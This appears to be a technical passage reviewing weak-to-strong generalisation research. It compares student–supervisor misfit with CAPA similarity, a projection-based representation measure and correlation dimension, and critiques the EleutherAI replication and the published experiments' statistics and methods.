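Tasks differ in ways that change the misfit without changing how much the student learned, such as the scale of the target. Dividing both misfit and gain by the supervisor's error removes the effect of scale. In the theorem's equality case, the normalized misfit is the fraction of the supervisor's error that the student removed.

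Rescaling doesn't remove the effect of the number of classes. Suppose two models are each right half the time, with independent errors. They disagree on 50 percent of items in a two-class task and 72 percent in a ten-class task with wrong answers spread evenly, although the accuracy gain is zero in both cases.

The representation floor also differs between tasks. With uncorrelated supervisor errors and plenty of weak labels, a linear student with a misfit of 1 has a gain of 1 on a task with no floor and 0.4 on a task with a floor of 0.3. A plot that combines many tasks can therefore show a trend that is absent from every individual task. For example, one task might have misfits of 0.05 and 0.10 with gains of 0.04 and 0.02, and another might have misfits of 0.30 and 0.35 with gains of 0.20 and 0.15. Gain falls as misfit rises within each task, but the overall trend across the four points is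 upward.

Including several very easy tasks adds to the problem by strengthening an upward trend. If both models answer almost everything correctly, the misfit and the gain are both close to zero. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, found four such tasks among the 25 datasets in its replication of the weak-to-strong experiment and left them out of its comparisons.

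The replication used one supervisor (a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters) and one student (Llama 3 with 8 billion), so the differences in its results come from the tasks. The team trained both with low-rank adapters, small matrices added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 remaining datasets, but the share of the performance gap it recovered varied widely.

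These results can't show whether misfit explains the variation, because the team did not report how often student and supervisor agreed. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" item above a randomly chosen "no" item. Misfit can't be calculated from the two AUCs, because models with the same AUC can make very different mistakes.

Two of EleutherAI's other experiments are relevant to what disagreement means. In one, the team fitted a simple classifier to the student's internal activations and dropped the weakly labelled items on which the classifier disagreed most with the supervisor, usually a tenth of the data. The students generally did worse than with ordinary training, whereas removing these items should have helped if the large disagreements had mostly been the supervisor's mistakes. The filter may have removed too many items that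 were difficult but correctly labelled.

In the other experiment, the student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy of the same model learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. For linear heads on one frozen representation, the theory predicts no improvement, because the second student can copy the first exactly.

### Similarity before training

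*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested a related predictor on a much larger set of runs. Its similarity measure, called CAPA, corrects for the agreement one would expect from the two models' accuracies alone. For one question, let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities the models give to option $o$. The observed agreement $A$ is the average over questions of

$$\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

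which is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If each question has $m$ options and the models give the correct one average probabilities of $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the agreement expected by chance is

$$A_0=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1},$$

and the similarity is $(A-A_0)/(1-A_0)$. It is 0 for two models with independent errors and positive if they make the same mistakes more often than that. For example, if both models give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on two-option questions, $A_0$ is 0.68. An observed agreement of 0.84 then gives a similarity of 0.5.

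If the models give answers without probabilities, their similarity on a two-class task is 1 − d/e, where d is the rate at which they disagree and e is the rate expected if their errors were independent. The measure therefore corrects disagreement for chance. The correction requires true labels only to estimate each model's accuracy.

The 180 runs covered 12 supervisor–student pairs on 15 tasks each. The supervisors were Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, phi-2 and a small Llama 3.2 model, and the students were Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training used low-rank adapters. Each task had up to 10,000 training items, split between supervisor and student, and 5,000 test items.

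Across these runs, the correlation between student–supervisor similarity and the student's improvement was −0.85, so students tended to improve more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. But this is similarity before weak-to-strong training, whereas misfit is the difference that remains afterwards.

They also measured improvement differently, as the student's final accuracy minus its own initial accuracy. The average improvement was 7.4 points. Of this, 4.1 points only brought the students level with their supervisors, and the remaining 3.3 were the accuracy gain. In general,

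$$\text{improvement}=\text{initial accuracy gap}+\text{accuracy gain},$$

where the gap is the supervisor's accuracy minus the student's initial accuracy. A student that starts far behind can improve a great deal just by catching up. Such students may also have been less similar to their supervisors, so part of the correlation could reflect the gap.

When the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation fell to −0.35. By the equation above, improvement and accuracy gain differ only by the gap, so they are perfectly correlated when the gap is held fixed. The −0.35 should therefore apply to the accuracy gain too, if the researchers measured the gap on the same test items. Similarity then accounts for about 12 percent (0.35²) of the variation that the gap leaves unexplained.

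The researchers report that this smaller correlation is statistically significant ($p<0.01$). But similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task, so the 180 runs are not independent tests. If each task counted only once, there would be 15 points, and a correlation of −0.35 would have a $p$-value of about 0.2. The original −0.85 would still be significant.

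Leaving out the three weakest supervisors probably strengthened the correlation. On some tasks they were less accurate than the student was at the start. Their errors may well have been quite different from their students' errors, in which case including them would have added runs with low similarity and negative improvement.

The published breakdown by model pair also allows a comparison of students under the same four supervisors. The table averages over supervisors and tasks.

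| Student | Accuracy where only the ceiling model was right | Accuracy where only the supervisor was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 38% |

Qwen2.5-7B corrected the most supervisor errors of this kind, but it also missed the most items that only the supervisor could answer. Both raise the disagreement rate. The first kind of item made up about 10 percent of the test set and the second about 3 percent. With these shares, Qwen gained about 0.4 points over Gemma on the first kind and lost about 0.3 points on the second, so its extra disagreement added very little accuracy.

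### What the student can learn and the supervisor cannot

Xue and colleagues predicted how good a student would be from the two models' representations, without true labels. Take $n$ unlabelled inputs. A matrix $P_w$ turns any list of $n$ labels into the closest list that the supervisor can learn from its representation, allowing for regularisation, and $P_s$ does the same for the student. If $y$ is the list of true labels, $(I-P_w)y$ is the part that the supervisor misses. Applying $P_s$ keeps the part of this error that the student would copy. They prove that, under their conditions, the mean squared difference between the weakly trained student and the strong ceiling is approximately

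$$\frac1n\,\|P_s(I-P_w)\,y\|^2.$$

They avoid using $y$ by taking the largest value this quantity could have over all label lists of a given size. Their measure is the operator norm $\|P_s(I-P_w)\|$, which is near 0 when the student can learn almost nothing that its supervisor cannot.

For example, let $u$ and $v$ be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let the target be $u+v$. The supervisor's representation contains only $u$, so it outputs $u$ and has an error of 1. Two students learn from its labels:

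| Student's representation | Measure | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $v$ separately | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| only the sum $u+v$ | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both students could learn the target from true labels. The first can also express the supervisor's output, so it copies the supervisor's omission of $v$. The second can output only multiples of the right answer, and the multiple closest to the supervisor's labels is half the right answer. The measure is lower for the second student because it can represent less of what the supervisor missed.

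Their experiments held the student fixed and varied the supervisor.

| Student | Training | Supervisors | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | linear head | 150 small molecular models | three molecular properties |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | linear head | 22 other embedding models | two sets of moral judgements |
| Qwen-7B | full fine-tuning | 28 smaller language models | SciQ, Amazon Polarity, CosmosQA |

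The measure had a strong positive rank correlation with the student's error in all three set-ups. The Qwen-7B result matters most because the theory assumes a frozen representation. This student had none, so Xue and colleagues used activations from the original pretrained models instead. Among the smaller supervisors, their measure still predicted the student's error well, although the number of activations predicted it poorly.

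Calculating the measure requires choosing how strongly to regularise and how much of each representation to keep. For Qwen-7B, they tried 98 combinations of these settings on each dataset and reported the best. Identifying the best combination requires knowing the students' true errors, so the reported figures are somewhat optimistic. However, even the worst combinations gave correlations of around 0.6.

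These correlations are with the student's error rather than its accuracy gain. The student's representation was the same throughout each set-up, so the measure could vary only with the supervisor's representation. The measure may have predicted the student's error partly by identifying better supervisors, whose students are usually better too. The study does not control for the supervisor's error, so it doesn't show how much the relation between the two representations adds to the prediction.

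The choice of outcome also helps explain an apparent conflict. Here, a student does best when it can learn little that its supervisor cannot, whereas the CAPA study found more improvement when the two models differed. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 10 and its student 4, while another supervisor has an error of 3 and its student 2. The second student is better, but the first has the larger gain, 6 compared with 1. Li and Cai emphasise that the most useful supervisor is not necessarily the one whose student gains the most.

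### Overlap between features

Dong and colleagues also argue that differences between the student and supervisor help. The supervisor in the example above errs because its representation can't capture part of the target, but in their theory the supervisor's error is mainly label noise, which the student averages out in the features that the two models don't share.

The correlation dimension measures the overlap between the two models' feature spaces as the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between them. It ranges from zero for orthogonal spaces to the number of dimensions for identical ones. With unlimited weak labels, the student keeps a fraction of the supervisor's error equal to the correlation dimension divided by the number of dimensions the supervisor uses. The rest of the supervisor's error equals both the misfit and the gain, so in this setting the correlation dimension predicts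 the misfit before training begins.

The synthetic experiments set the overlap directly. The supervisor used 200 dimensions, the student used 100, and the correlation dimension was 10, 50 or 90. The theory predicts that when weak labels are plentiful, the student should keep 5, 25 or 45 percent of the supervisor's noise-related error, respectively. The measured errors matched the theory well, and students with less overlap recovered more of the performance gap. But when label noise was very low, some students did not beat their supervisors.

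The experiments on real data are less convincing because of how Dong and colleagues estimated the overlap. In the face-age task, the five ResNet supervisors had 512 or 2,048 features and the CLIP student had 768, so the researchers connected the two spaces with a random matrix. Two randomly oriented subspaces with $d_s$ and $d_w$ dimensions, inside a space of $D$ dimensions, have an expected correlation dimension of $d_sd_w/D$. The last column gives this expected value for each supervisor, with $d_s = 443$ for the CLIP student and $D$ equal to the smaller of the two models' feature counts.

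| Supervisor | Dimensions used | Published correlation dimension | Expected from random orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 194 | 167.6 | 167.9 |
| ResNet34 | 150 | 130.0 | 129.8 |
| ResNet50 | 522 | 301.1 | 301.1 |
| ResNet101 | 615 | 354.5 | 354.7 |
| ResNet152 | 589 | 339.9 | 339.7 |

The figures are nearly identical, so the published values reflect the sizes of the feature spaces and are almost no evidence of whether the models share features. Dividing them by the supervisor's own dimensions gives about 0.87 for the two smaller ResNets and 0.58 for the three larger ones. The finding that students did better when this ratio was lower is therefore a comparison between two groups of supervisors.

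The same calculation comes within 8 percent of all four published values in an experiment with coloured digits, if $D$ is the larger feature count. In a third experiment, the language model Electra learned to classify film reviews with four BERT models of increasing size as supervisors, this time with full fine-tuning. The published correlation dimension fell from 81 for the smallest supervisor to 9 for the largest. Random orientation would produce a similar fall, from 111 to 7, because the method compared more parameters for larger supervisors, so the experiment can't separate the effect of overlap from that of supervisor size.

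### What misfit adds

The measures differ in when a researcher can calculate them and in what the experiments asked them to predict.

| Measure | When available | True labels needed | Outcome tested | What mainly varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPA similarity | before weak-to-strong training | to estimate accuracies | improvement over the student's own start | task |
| $\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\rVert$ | before training | only to tune its settings | student's error | supervisor |
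| Correlation dimension | before training | none, or some for the number of dimensions | share of the performance gap recovered | supervisor |
| Misfit | after training | none | gain | task, supervisor or student |

The measures available before training can help a developer choose among many supervisors without training a student for each. But they give the same value whether the student trains for one pass or ten. Misfit reflects what the student learned, including the effects of the loss and the stopping point. Under the squared loss, misfit is also in the same units as the gain, so the theory predicts a specific value for the gain, whereas the other measures have mostly been judged by whether they rank runs correctly.

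None of these studies compares its measure with misfit. The CAPA researchers tried two other similarity measures, also calculated before training, and found the same trend with somewhat weaker correlations. Xue and colleagues compared their measure only with measures of size.

The Qwen-7B experiment would suit a direct comparison of the representation measure and misfit. Its 28 supervisors and three datasets give 84 fully fine-tuned students, and researchers would need only each model's outputs on the test set to calculate misfit. They could first predict each student's error from its supervisor's error, then check how much each measure improves the prediction. Repeating the analysis with students paired with supervisors that did not train them would show how much of any improvement depends on which supervisor trained which student.
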